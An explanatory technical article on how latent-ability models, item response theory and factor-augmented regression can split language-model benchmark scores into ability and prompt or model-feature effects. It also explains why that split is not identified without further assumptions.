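# Separating a model's latent capability from known prompt features in benchmark scores

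## Benchmark scores, latent ability and what identification means

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators use to compare language models. A program or a person grades each model's answers, and the share marked correct is the model's score. That score depends on the model's capability, but also on how the evaluator worded the questions, how the grading program extracted an answer from the model's text, and which kinds of question the benchmark contains. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and leaderboards rank models by them. Most readers still take a higher score to mean a more capable model.

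A latent variable model infers an unobserved ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A regression estimates the effects of known features (also called covariates), which are observable properties such as the format of a prompt or the length of an answer. A hybrid model combines the two to try to split a score into a part due to the tested model's ability and parts due to the known features. The split is identified if only one such split fits the data best, but quite often several fit equally well.

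### The table behind a score

Every benchmark result starts out as a table with one row per model and one column per item. An item is usually a single question, but when a developer publishes only totals, the whole benchmark has to be treated as one item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI, calls this table a "response matrix" and lists dozens of examples. One of them, for the multiple-choice test of academic knowledge MMLU-Pro, has 48 models and 12,257 items.

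The table really has a third dimension. To put an item to a model, an evaluator needs a prompt template: the instruction, the layout of the options, the form in which the answer should come back. Write $Y_{ijt}=1$ if model $i$ answers item $j$ correctly under template $t$, and $Y_{ijt}=0$ if not. With $J$ items, the familiar accuracy score is

$$\bar Y_{it}=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}Y_{ijt}.$$

The subscript $t$ stays on the left-hand side, although leaderboards usually drop it. Suppose model A scores 80% under one template and 70% under another, while model B scores 75% under both. An evaluator who ran only the first template would report that A is better, and one who ran only the second would report that B is, even though both calculated the scores correctly.

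Averaging over items also hides differences between models. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found two 70-billion-parameter models whose totals on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, differed by seven correct answers out of 5,761. One was better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction, so a benchmark with a different mix of items would have separated them.

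### How far the prompt moves a score

The best-known figure comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, in which Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the separators, spacing, capitalization and numbering style of prompts for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, differed by as much as 76 points between formats with the same meaning. That was the extreme case, and with ten random formats per task, the median gap between best and worst was 7.5 points across the models they compared. Perhaps more troubling, the formats that suited one model often did not suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one format, the other model led by at least two points under a different format about 14% of the time. Applying the same correction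 for each template to every model would not have fixed such comparisons.

Those models are long obsolete, and the 76-point figure shouldn't be applied to newer ones. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models by editing the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks in ways meant to preserve the meaning, and recorded the drop in score from the clean prompt to the worst edit of each kind. Averaged over the benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic's flagship of late 2025) lost 6.5 points to typos and other word-level noise, 1.9 to stray characters around the prompt and 0.4 to paraphrase. OpenAI's GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3, 0.8 and 5.7 points respectively. Typos damage the question more than the template, so the other two kinds of edit are more comparable to the 2023 results, and the losses from those ranged from 0.4 to 5.7 points. Small open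 models still fared much worse. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, lost 21.6 points to stray characters. Among six open models, a single edit changed the ranking in 63% of cases.

Newer models appear even less sensitive to changes in wording, though the evidence is thinner. *CombEval* (2026) tests combinatorial counting with problems that each appear in a machine-generated template and in a natural-language rewrite. The share of problems that GPT-5.5 solved in both wordings was only 0.76% below its accuracy on the original wording, while weaker models showed larger gaps.

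Very large effects still occur, though, and most of them have a mundane cause. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, ran four open models under five "wrappers", templates that differ in the output format they request. The gap between the best and worst wrapper, averaged over seven tasks, was 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B and 76.3 points for Phi-4. Phi-4 had the same knowledge under every wrapper, but when the instructions called for a bare JSON object (a standard machine-readable format), it put a code-block marker in front of 85% of its answers. The grading program could read only 2.8% of its answers and counted the rest as wrong. Mehta also capped answers at 24 tokens (word fragments), which is tight for a wrapper that requests reasoning first and may well have widened the range.

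Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, studied the same problem by comparing grading methods. They tested Gemma-2, a small Google model, on the science test ARC-Challenge using twelve prompt templates. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates when its answer was taken to be the option it assigned the highest probability, and 0.005 when a second language model judged whether its written answer matched the key.

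A single template can greatly change the share of score variance attributed to prompts. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) gave the knowledge test MMLU to three models under four templates and got average accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. Differences between prompts made up 2.7% of the variance of the estimated score. Messing excluded a fifth template that lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, because of which many responses were cut off at the length limit. Including that template and marking those responses wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

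Some template effects have not been shown to come from unreadable answers or a weak grader. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) moved the task instruction away from the text that small open models had to classify. Accuracy fell by 6 to 47 points in all ten combinations of five models and two short-text tasks. The same move had no consistent effect on two reasoning benchmarks. So the size of a template effect depends on the item as well as the model.

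As of late 2026, it is reasonable to expect prompt features to shift a strong model's score by a few points when the templates are sensible and the grader is tolerant. Shifts of tens of points remain possible with a small model or a mismatch between template and grader. How much of a score counts as ability also depends on what the score is for, which someone has to decide beforehand because no measurement can settle it. For example, failure to return clean JSON is a real shortcoming in a product that needs JSON but a nuisance in a test of grade-school science.

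### From scores to latent ability

Psychologists developed item response theory for school and aptitude tests, where two pupils may sit different papers and a raw mark means little on its own. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) applies the theory directly to language models, with the model in place of the pupil and the benchmark question, or item, in place of the exam question. Each model $i$ has a latent (unobserved) ability $\theta_i$, which the analyst infers from the model's results across items. Each item $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$ on the same scale.

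Ability and difficulty can be any number, whereas a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. The logistic link converts one into the other:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},\qquad x=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The quantity $x$ is the log odds, or logit, of success. Zero means an even chance, positive values mean success is likelier than failure.

The simplest model of this family is the Rasch model, after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. For a single template it sets the log odds equal to ability minus difficulty:

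$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\theta_i-b_j.$$

Under the Rasch model, the number of correct answers contains all the information in the responses about the evaluated model's ability. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* lists this property among the reasons for the Rasch model's special status. Ranking models by accuracy on a common set of items therefore gives the same order as ranking them by Rasch ability, and improving on that ranking requires a richer model than Rasch.

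The two-parameter model adds a loading $\lambda_j>0$, which item response theory calls discrimination:

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\lambda_j(\theta_i-b_j).$$

A high loading means that the chance of success rises steeply with ability. An item with a loading near zero gives almost no information about ability. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, found that many such items had the wrong answer in the key. Plain accuracy gives low-loading items the same weight as every other item.

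Suppose a model has ability $\theta=1.2$ and an item has difficulty $b=0.4$ and loading $\lambda=1.5$. The log odds of a correct answer are $1.5\times(1.2-0.4)=1.2$, so the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1.2})\approx0.77$. With a loading of 1, as in the Rasch model, the log odds would be 0.8 and the probability 0.69.

A prompt effect that is constant in log odds changes accuracy less near the top of the scale. Suppose a bad template lowers every model's log odds of success by 0.5. A model that would otherwise succeed half the time drops to about 38%, a loss of 12 points, while one that would otherwise succeed 95% of the time drops to 92%, a loss of 3. So part of the apparent steadiness of strong models in the prompt studies could be a ceiling effect.

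Many published tables hold only one percentage per benchmark. For those the usual choice is the linear factor model,

$$y_{ij}=\mu_j+\lambda_j\theta_i+\varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $y_{ij}$ is model $i$'s score on benchmark $j$, $\mu_j$ is the benchmark's average when abilities have mean zero, $\lambda_j$ is again the loading, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever remains. With several abilities (a factor for mathematics and one for coding, say) the product $\lambda_j\theta_i$ becomes a sum of such products, one per factor.

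All three models assume that once ability is fixed, results on different items are independent, so only ability can make a model's successes correlate. This assumption gives $\theta$ its meaning, but a template that a model handles badly will lower many of its results at once, which looks the same as low ability in the table.

Luo and colleagues refitted an item response model to 1,348 language models, adding terms for a known feature, the correct answer's category ("Yes", "No", "A", "B" and so on). Two models whose totals differed by 14 correct answers out of 5,761 moved hundreds of ranks in opposite directions when the estimated contribution of answer category was removed from their scores. The adjusted ranks aren't necessarily the true ones, because items whose answer is "No" may also require different abilities from items whose answer is "Yes".

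### What it means for a quantity to be identified

Suppose we know only that two numbers add up to 10. The first could be 3, 8 or −40, and knowing the sum to more decimal places would not help us find it. The individual numbers are therefore not identified, even though their sum is.

A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) states this formally as the condition that two sets of parameter values must be identical if they imply the same probabilities for every cell of the table.

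An evaluator who tests a model under only one template can estimate only the sum of the model's ability $\theta$ and the template's effect $g$. Suppose every item has difficulty 0, the template adds an unknown amount $g$ to the log odds of a correct answer, and the model answers 66.8% of items correctly. Then $\theta+g=0.7$. An ability of 1.2 with a harmful template ($g=-0.5$), 0.7 with a neutral one ($g=0$), and 0.2 with a helpful one ($g=0.5$) all fit the score equally well.

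Estimation error is a different problem. With 100 independent items, the standard error of that 66.8% is about 4.7 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is about 0.5. More items make the estimate of the sum $\theta+g$ more precise, but they don't help separate $\theta$ from $g$. Narrow error bars can even make things worse, because they make an estimate of the wrong quantity look precise. Messing demonstrated a version of this on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, by replacing the voters with language models as judges. The target was the average result over all the judges and prompts in the study. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals from a single judge and prompt covered it reasonably often with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000.

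Testing the same model on the same items under a second template identifies the difference between the two template effects. If the log odds under the second template are 1.2, that difference is −0.5. The absolute level is still not identified, because every question has to be put to the model in some template. The evaluator has to choose one template as the reference or set the average effect to zero, and "ability" then means ability under that convention.

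Some gaps in identification are harmless because they leave the order of the models' abilities unchanged. In the Rasch and two-parameter models, adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty leaves all probabilities unchanged. In the two-parameter model, so does doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving all loadings. Analysts remove this freedom by convention, typically by giving abilities mean 0 and variance 1 and requiring positive loadings. Qu and colleagues prove that, with non-negative loadings, any remaining freedom cannot change the order of the models' abilities. But a trade-off between ability and a template effect can change the order if different models ran under different templates.

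An unobserved quantity can perfectly well be identified. Take the linear factor model with one ability, scores rescaled to variance 1, and remainders that are independent across benchmarks. The correlation between benchmarks $j$ and $k$ is then $\lambda_j\lambda_k$. Two benchmarks supply one correlation for two unknown loadings, which is the sum problem again in the form of a product. Three benchmarks supply three. If the correlations are 0.72 (first and second), 0.63 (first and third) and 0.56 (second and third), then

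$$\lambda_1^2=\frac{0.72\times0.63}{0.56}=0.81,$$

so $\lambda_1=0.9$, and the other two loadings come out at 0.8 and 0.7. Nobody observed the ability, yet the data and the assumptions fix how strongly each benchmark responds to it. Drop the assumption of independent remainders and the solution is no longer unique.

The effect of a prompt template is easy to separate from a model's ability, because an evaluator can rerun the same model with another template. Model size and answer length are harder to separate, because nobody can rerun a model at a different size, and the length of its answers may be related to how well it reasons. When one model outscores another, some of the gap may come from latent ability and some from the direct effects of known features, meaning their effects with ability held fixed. We want to know how much each contributes, and under what assumptions we could work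 this out from a table of scores.

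## The hybrid model of hidden factors and observed features

Economists combined hidden factors with observed variables long before language model benchmarks existed. Statistical agencies publish hundreds of monthly series on output, prices, employment and interest rates, and a forecaster could in principle use all of them to predict any one. With so many predictors and only a few hundred months of data, ordinary regression fits much of the noise. But the series also move together, as when most of them fall in a recession, so a few hidden factors may contain most of the useful information.

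### Factors in economic forecasting

Stock and Watson applied this idea in two steps in *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors* (2002). They first extracted the factors with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the series that accounts for as much of their joint variation as possible, then another that does the same for the remaining variation, and so on. They then ran an ordinary regression of the target on the first few sums. The method descends from principal component regression, which *Sufficient Forecasting Using Factor Models* (2015) traces to work by Kendall and Hotelling in 1957.

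Stock and Watson's forecasting equation already had room for observed variables:

$$y_{t+h}=f_t^{\top}\gamma+w_t^{\top}\beta+\varepsilon_{t+h}.$$

Here $y_{t+h}$ is the target $h$ months ahead, $f_t$ holds the factors, $w_t$ holds observed variables such as past values of the target, and $\varepsilon_{t+h}$ is the error. In *Confidence Intervals for Diffusion Index Forecasts and Inference for Factor-Augmented Regressions*, Bai and Ng (2006) showed how to compute error bars for the coefficients. They also noted that the data determine the factors only up to mixing. For example, replacing two factors with their sum and difference, and adjusting their coefficients $\gamma$ to match, leaves the fit unchanged. Mixing the factors doesn't change the coefficients $\beta$ on the observed variables, so an economist can interpret $\beta$ without knowing what each factor means.

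Stock and Watson used 149 monthly series to forecast the growth of US industrial production over the next twelve months. The factors cut the average squared error to 0.58 of that from a forecast based on the index's own past, while a regression on eleven well-known leading indicators cut it only to 0.86. One factor alone hardly helped (0.94), but two brought the ratio down to 0.62. *Revisiting Asymptotic Theory for Principal Component Estimators of Approximate Factor Models* (2023) points out that principal components are ordered by how much they explain of the predictors, which may not be the order of their usefulness for the target. Adding past growth as an observed variable made the forecast worse (0.69). Stock and Watson's earlier paper, *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes*, forecast eight series from 215 predictors.

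Estimating the effect of one observed variable is much more demanding than forecasting, because it requires $\beta$ itself to be right, not just the sum of the terms. *Regression with Many Generated Controls* (2026) examines a regression of an outcome on the variable of interest plus the principal components of many control variables. If the controls aren't rich enough, the procedure yields "a more precise estimate of the wrong thing". Benchmarking carries the same risk, since the reason for splitting a score is to interpret its parts.

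### A regression that contains both simpler models

In the equation above, the observed variables $w_t$ can come from outside the panel that supplied the factors. Fan, Lou and Yu (2022), in *Are Latent Factor Regression and Sparse Regression Adequate?*, instead used what the factors leave unexplained inside the panel. They write the vector of predictors $x$ and the outcome $y$ as

$$x=Bf+u,\qquad y=f^{\top}\gamma+u^{\top}\beta+\varepsilon,$$

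where the matrix $B$ holds the loadings of the predictors on the factors $f$, and $u$ is the part of each predictor that the factors don't explain. Since $u=x-Bf$, we can replace $u$ in the second equation:

$$y=f^{\top}\gamma+(x-Bf)^{\top}\beta+\varepsilon=x^{\top}\beta+f^{\top}\varphi+\varepsilon,\qquad \varphi=\gamma-B^{\top}\beta.$$

Suppose there is one factor and one predictor, with $B=0.8$, $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0.5$. When the factor rises by one unit, the predictor rises by 0.8, which raises the outcome by $0.8\times0.5=0.4$. The outcome rises by 1 in total, so the remaining 0.6, which is $\varphi$, doesn't pass through the predictor.

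Setting $\beta=0$ gives pure factor regression, in which the predictors matter only for the information they give about the factors. Setting $\varphi=0$ gives ordinary regression on $x$, in which the factors add nothing once we know the predictors. (In the example this would require $\gamma=0.4$.) With more predictors than observations, ordinary regression has no unique solution, so statisticians usually assume that most entries of $\beta$ are zero and call the result sparse regression.

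Fan and colleagues test each simplification against the full model. To test factor regression, they estimate $f$ with principal components, take what is left of the predictors as $u$, and estimate $\beta$ with the lasso, a regression that penalizes the size of coefficients and sets many to exactly zero. The penalty biases the estimates towards zero, which they correct for. They then simulate how large the largest corrected coefficient would be if every true coefficient were zero, and reject factor regression if the actual value exceeds 95% of the simulated values.

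The test of sparse regression splits the data in two. It uses one part to pick a short list of predictors that seem to matter, and the other to fit the regression with and without the factors. It rejects sparse regression if adding the factors reduces the squared errors by more than chance would explain. Using the same data for both steps made the test reject far too often.

In simulations with 200 observations and normally distributed noise, the test of factor regression wrongly rejected it in 4 to 5% of runs, close to the intended 5%. When three predictors had true coefficients of 0.1, the test rejected factor regression in 25 to 71% of runs, depending on the setup, and with coefficients of 0.2, in over 99%. So the test can easily miss small effects in a dataset of that size.

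They then applied the models to 134 monthly US economic series, predicting housing starts in the Northeast and the five-year Treasury rate in two periods. The table gives the share of squared error that each model removed, compared with predicting the average of the previous 90 months.

| Target and period | Both | Sparse regression only | Factors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing starts, 1992–2007 | 0.632 | 0.584 | 0.428 |
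| Treasury rate, 1992–2007 | 0.705 | 0.631 | 0.122 |
| Housing starts, 2010–2020 | 0.694 | 0.450 | 0.219 |
| Treasury rate, 2010–2020 | 0.657 | 0.540 | 0.233 |

The tests rejected pure factor regression in all four cases and sparse regression in three. The exception was housing starts in the earlier period, where sparse regression also came closest to the full model. For these data at least, a forecaster who used only the factors would have discarded a lot of information. The result doesn't show what the factors are, but forecasters don't need to know that.

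### Ability as the common cause of the scores

In these forecasting regressions, the analyst extracts factors from the predictors and uses them to explain a separate outcome. *Factor Models with Sparse VAR Idiosyncratic Components* (Krampe and Margaritella, 2021) is closer to benchmarking because the same panel of series supplies both the factors and the outcomes. It extracts factors from the panel, then predicts the part of each series they leave unexplained from recent values of the other series' unexplained parts.

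A table of benchmark scores contains only outcomes, so the analyst infers ability from the scores and then uses it to explain those same scores. This isn't circular, because many items share one ability and a handful of items can be enough to determine the loadings. But it assumes that ability is the common cause of the scores. The economists didn't need such a causal assumption, because a factor that merely summarizes the data can still forecast well. If a benchmark factor summarizes something other than ability, such as how well each model handles one awkward template, then calling it ability is a mistake, even if the factor fits the scores well.

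We can imitate the economists more closely by extracting factors from some benchmarks and using them to predict another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes one such method, observational scaling laws, which condenses a set of benchmark scores into a few "capability" components and uses them to predict performance on new tasks. This is a good way to forecast a score, but because the components are derived from scores, they still reflect whatever known features affected those scores.

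Psychometricians have a model that deals with the features explicitly. Ouyang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Inference for Covariate-Adjusted and Interpretable Generalized Factor Model*, developed a general version for educational tests, to find out whether a question favors pupils of a particular gender, race or country over others with the same ability. With language models in place of pupils, one ability and one known feature, their equation becomes

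$$\eta_{ij}=\mu_j+\lambda_j\theta_i+\beta_jx_i.$$

The score index $\eta_{ij}$ determines how well model $i$ does on item $j$. For right-or-wrong answers it is usually the log odds of success, and for a benchmark percentage it can be the expected score. The intercept $\mu_j$ is the index for a model with ability zero and feature value zero, so it measures how easy the item is. In the two-parameter model, $\lambda_j(\theta_i-b_j)$ multiplies out to $-\lambda_jb_j+\lambda_j\theta_i$, so the intercept is $-\lambda_jb_j$. The loading $\lambda_j$ and the ability $\theta_i$ have the same meaning as before. The feature $x_i$ is an observed property of the model, such as the logarithm of its size. Its direct effect $\beta_j$ is the change in the index for item $j$ when the feature rises by one unit and ability stays the same. With several abilities or features, $\lambda_j\theta_i$ or $\beta_jx_i$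 becomes a sum of products.

The earlier item has difficulty 0.4 and loading 1.5, so its intercept is $-0.6$. For a model with ability 1.2, ability contributes 1.8, and the log odds of success are 1.2, a 77% chance. If the model also has a feature with $x_i=1$ and $\beta_j=-0.5$, the log odds fall to 0.7 and the chance to 67%.

The model adds random variation after computing the index $\eta_{ij}$. For right-or-wrong answers, the logistic link turns the index into a probability. Some analysts instead use the probit link, which makes the same conversion with the normal distribution, and for percentages they add a normally distributed error to the index. Ouyang and colleagues also assume that results on different items are independent given both ability and the features. A shared feature can therefore explain some of the correlation between items, all of which ability had to explain in the model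 without features.

In the two-parameter model, a model with higher ability has a better chance on every item, as Luo and colleagues note. That no longer holds when the extra terms, the direct effects, differ between items. Let model A have ability 1.0 and model B ability 0.8, on two items with loading 1 and intercept 0. If B has a feature that adds 0.5 on the first item and nothing on the second, B leads 1.3 to 1.0 on the first and trails 0.8 to 1.0 on the second. A benchmark full of items like the first would rank B above A, even though B has lower ability. Correcting the ranking requires an estimate of the direct effect.

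When $\beta_j=0$ for every item, models with equal ability have the same chance of answering each item correctly, whatever group they belong to. Psychometricians call this measurement invariance. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) lists it among the substantive conditions for treating an estimated ability as a measure that holds across populations.

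### Two places where a feature can enter

The equation for $\eta_{ij}$ is the measurement equation. It describes how scores arise from ability and features. A feature can also help predict ability, which calls for an ability equation:

$$\theta_i=\delta x_i+\zeta_i.$$

Here $\delta$ is the expected difference in ability between models whose feature differs by one unit, and $\zeta_i$ is the part of ability that the feature doesn't predict. Putting this into the measurement equation gives

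$$\eta_{ij}=\mu_j+(\beta_j+\lambda_j\delta)x_i+\lambda_j\zeta_i.$$

The bracket is the feature's total effect on item $j$, which consists of the direct effect $\beta_j$ and the indirect effect through ability, $\lambda_j\delta$.

For example, suppose a small model ($x=0$) and a large one ($x=1$) differ only in size, and both answer three items with loadings of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The small model has an even chance of getting each item right. Size could raise ability by 0.6, or it could leave ability unchanged and add 0.6 directly to the log odds of every item, perhaps because larger models are better at giving answers in the format the grading program expects.

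| Loading of the item | Large model, if size raises ability | Large model, if size acts directly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.4% | 64.6% |
| 1.0 | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| 1.5 | 71.1% | 64.6% |
| Average | 64.4% | 64.6% |

The averages are nearly the same, so an evaluator who saw only those could not tell whether size raises ability, which would make the large model more capable, or acts directly, which would leave the two models equally capable. The pattern across items does differ, because an effect that runs through ability grows with the loading. Loadings vary enough for that to matter. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which counts safe responses as correct answers, found that they differed about tenfold within each of eight benchmarks. But the equation also allows direct effects of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, which would reproduce the ability column exactly, so telling the two explanations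 apart requires an assumption about the direct effects.

Researchers who study model size usually put it in the ability equation alone. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, explain benchmark scores by a few latent skills and make each skill depend on the number of parameters $s$ and the number of training tokens $t$:

$$\theta_{ik}=\alpha_{ik}+\beta_{k1}\log s+\beta_{k2}\log t+\beta_{k3}\log s\,\log t.$$

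In this equation, $i$ stands for a model family, such as Llama 3, and $k$ for a skill. The constant $\alpha_{ik}$ measures how efficiently the family turns computing power into skill, and it absorbs unobserved differences such as data quality. The $\beta$s here are slopes in the ability equation, not direct effects. They are the same for all families, so one model from a new family is enough to estimate that family's constants.

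In *Sloth*, size and training data can affect a score only through the skills. The equation also has no counterpart to $\zeta_i$ for individual models, so two models from one family with the same size and training tokens must have identical skills. These restrictions suit the purpose of predicting a large model's score before it is trained. They are less suitable for testing whether size affects scores directly, because they rule out such an effect. If large models score higher only because they follow answer formats better, *Sloth* will count this as skill.

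Kearns also argues that a model's size should inform its capabilities and that capabilities should inform scores, with measurement error in between. Ordinary factor models leave out size, which psychologists could do because human test-takers have nothing like a parameter count. But size predicts language models' performance so strongly that, according to Kearns, the extracted "ability" is little more than a proxy for size.

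The choice of equation is harder for a feature such as the language of the prompt. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compares results on multiple-choice items translated into several languages, using a Rasch model in which each language model has a separate ability for each language, but each item has the same difficulty in every translation. When we subtract a model's log odds of answering an item correctly in one language from its log odds in another, the difficulty cancels out and leaves the difference in ability. If a model's log odds on an item are 1.0 in English and 0.4 in Swahili, its ability is 0.6 lower in Swahili.

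An analyst could instead give the model a single ability and add a direct effect of $-0.6$ for Swahili prompts, and the probabilities would be identical. Someone choosing a model for Swahili speakers would probably want to count the language difference as ability, whereas someone asking whether the model knows the facts at all might prefer to treat it as an obstacle to showing that knowledge. The assumption of equal difficulty can also be wrong. A clumsy translation makes an item harder, and an analysis that assumes equal difficulty would count the resulting loss as lower ability in that language.

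### What a feature belongs to

So far the feature has described either a model or a prompt. In general it can vary with the model $i$, the item $j$ and the template $t$, so we can write it as $x_{ijt}$. Knowing which of these subscripts a feature needs helps us work out how it could become correlated with ability.

Item features include the subject, the length of the question, the number of options and the category of the correct answer. If every model answers every item, all models face the same mix of these features, so the mix can't be correlated with ability. It can be when models answer different items. In adaptive testing, for example, a program chooses each item based on the model's earlier results, so stronger models get harder items, along with any other features those items tend to have. Features can also be correlated with loadings. If long questions happen to have high loadings,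 strong models will gain more on them than weak models do, and an analyst who assumes equal loadings may mistake this for a separate ability to handle long questions.

An evaluator chooses the prompt template, and can keep its features uncorrelated with ability by running every model under every template. The correlation arises when scores come from different sources. A developer that reports its own results may have tuned the template to its own model, and a developer with the staff to do this well may also train better models. Using a conversational format only for models trained to follow instructions has a similar effect, because those models differ from the rest in more than their prompts.

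Model features, such as size, family and amount of training data, are correlated with ability because developers build larger models to get more capable ones. Developers that can afford a very large model can often afford better data too, so a comparison between large and small models reflects differences in data as well as size.

**Answer features**, such as length, headings or the presence of a worked solution, are the hardest to handle because the model produces them after reading the item. A capable model may write more because it carries out more steps. In that case ability affects length, and an equation that predicts ability from length has the causal direction backwards. Writing out the steps may also help the model find the right answer. If ability produces correct answers partly through length, comparing models at equal length removes some of the ability the evaluator wanted to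 measure. A hard item may also make a model ramble and then fail.

### Fitting the model in two steps or one

The economists' two-step procedure is simple, but its results on benchmark scores can depend on the order of the steps. Suppose size raises ability but has no direct effect on scores. An analyst who first regresses the scores on size and then extracts a factor from the residuals will attribute to size everything associated with it, and recover only $\zeta_i$, the part of ability that size doesn't predict. If size instead directly affects all items and is unrelated to ability, an analyst who extracts the factor first will find that large models do better on every item and mistake this for ability. Kearns makes a similar criticism of observational scaling laws, whose main component is another proxy for size.

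Estimated factors also contain error, which carries over into the second step. Bai and Ng showed that this error has a negligible effect on the regression coefficients when the number of series is large compared with the square root of the number of observations. With few series or weak factors, the error can bias the coefficients, and *Bias Correction in Factor-Augmented Regression Models with Weak Factors* (2025) proposes one correction.

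Joint estimation fits abilities, loadings and feature effects together. Ouyang and colleagues look for the values of all the unknowns that maximize the probability of the whole table. Their algorithm alternates between two easier problems. It first holds the abilities fixed and estimates each item's intercept, loading and direct effects, which amounts to an ordinary regression for each item. It then holds those estimates fixed and updates the abilities, repeating both steps until the fitted values barely change. Maia Polo and colleagues also fit *Sloth* jointly, by gradient descent. This takes seconds on a laptop but can end in a solution that is only locally best, so they suggest running it from several starting points.

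A common variant treats abilities as draws from a normal distribution and averages over them while estimating the item parameters. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses this approach, then estimates each model's ability with the item parameters held fixed. It also adds prior distributions that discourage extreme item parameters, because language model evaluations have far more items than human tests and far fewer models than the thousands of people who typically take those tests.

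Joint estimation isn't always practical. Fan, Jiang and Sun (2019), in *Bayesian Factor-adjusted Sparse Regression*, found that averaging over all possible factors in a regression with many predictors required an integral that couldn't be computed in reasonable time, so they estimated the factors first. For most benchmark tables the joint fit is feasible, and it avoids attributing the shared variation to whichever part is estimated first. But it doesn't separate ability from direct effects by itself. Ouyang and colleagues' algorithm finds one of infinitely many maxima with the same fit, and they have to impose further conditions to choose among them.

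## Why the split is not unique when features and ability are correlated

Ouyang and colleagues' algorithm has infinitely many equally good solutions because ability and direct effects can substitute for each other. In the three-item example above, an ability difference of 0.6 was interchangeable with direct effects of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The same substitution works for an ability difference of any size, any number of items and any feature that varies between models.

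### How the swap works

The measurement equation sets the score index to $\eta_{ij}=\mu_j+\lambda_j\theta_i+\beta_jx_i$. Pick any number $a$, add $a$ times the feature to every model's ability, and subtract $a$ times the loading from every direct effect:

$$\theta_i^*=\theta_i+a\,x_i,\qquad \beta_j^*=\beta_j-a\,\lambda_j.$$

The index for model $i$ on item $j$ is then

$$\mu_j+\lambda_j(\theta_i+a\,x_i)+(\beta_j-a\,\lambda_j)\,x_i=\mu_j+\lambda_j\theta_i+\beta_jx_i,$$

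because the two terms containing $a$ cancel. Every predicted score stays the same, whichever link turns the index into a score. With several abilities and features, Ouyang and colleagues show that the same thing happens for each pairing of an ability with a feature. Three abilities and two features therefore leave six numbers that no amount of data of this kind can pin down.

If the feature equals 1 for every model, the swap is the harmless shift of all abilities and difficulties described earlier. Real features vary across models, so the swap changes some models' abilities more than others' and can change the models' order.

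Psychometricians have long dealt with this problem when comparing groups of people. They call a direct effect "differential item functioning" and a difference in the groups' ability "impact". Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, give an example with five Rasch items and two groups. In one account, the first three items work the same way for both groups, and the last two are easier for the second group by 0.6 and 0.8 in log odds. In the other, the second group's average ability is 0.8 higher than in the first account, the first three items are each harder for that group by 0.8, the fourth is harder by 0.2, and the fifth works the same way for both groups. The two accounts imply exactly the same distribution of answers.

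*DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) cites a theorem showing that, in the standard two-group case, two sets of parameters fit equally well only if they differ by such a swap. The data therefore leave exactly one number undetermined. The theorem assumes right-or-wrong answers, at least three items, one normally distributed ability whose scale is set in the first group, and the same loading for each item in both groups. Wallin and Huang show that if loadings can differ between groups, the data also don't determine the spread of ability in the second group, since we could double all of that group's abilities and halve all its loadings without changing any prediction.

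### Rotation is a separate problem

With several abilities, we can also mix them with one another and adjust the loadings to compensate. Factor analysts call this rotation, and it doesn't change the direct effects. The swap mixes the features into the abilities and changes the direct effects, but not the loadings. With only one ability, rotation reduces to a change of scale or sign, but the swap is still possible.

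The usual way to remove rotational ambiguity is to decide in advance what some benchmarks measure. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) do this in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, which covers hundreds of open models on twelve benchmarks. They assume that each of their chosen anchor benchmarks measures a single ability, and they set the variance of each ability's family-level part to 1. *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (2025) gives the minimum requirement for $K$ correlated abilities, which is that each ability must have at least $K-1$ items it doesn't influence.

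Anchor benchmarks don't prevent the swap, because a benchmark can measure only mathematics and still favor large models directly. Cai and colleagues avoid the problem by letting size and training data affect scores only through ability, as *Sloth* does, which leaves no direct effects to swap with ability. But this is an assumption about the benchmarks, and the model's fit can't distinguish it from the alternatives that a swap would produce.

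The economists' factors could be rotated, but the swap was ruled out because they estimated the factors from a separate panel of series, using an equation that excluded the observed variables. Adding a multiple of an observed variable to a factor would have worsened the fit to that panel. Benchmark analysis has to estimate both the abilities and the direct effects from the same table of scores, so it has no such check.

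### What the scores do determine

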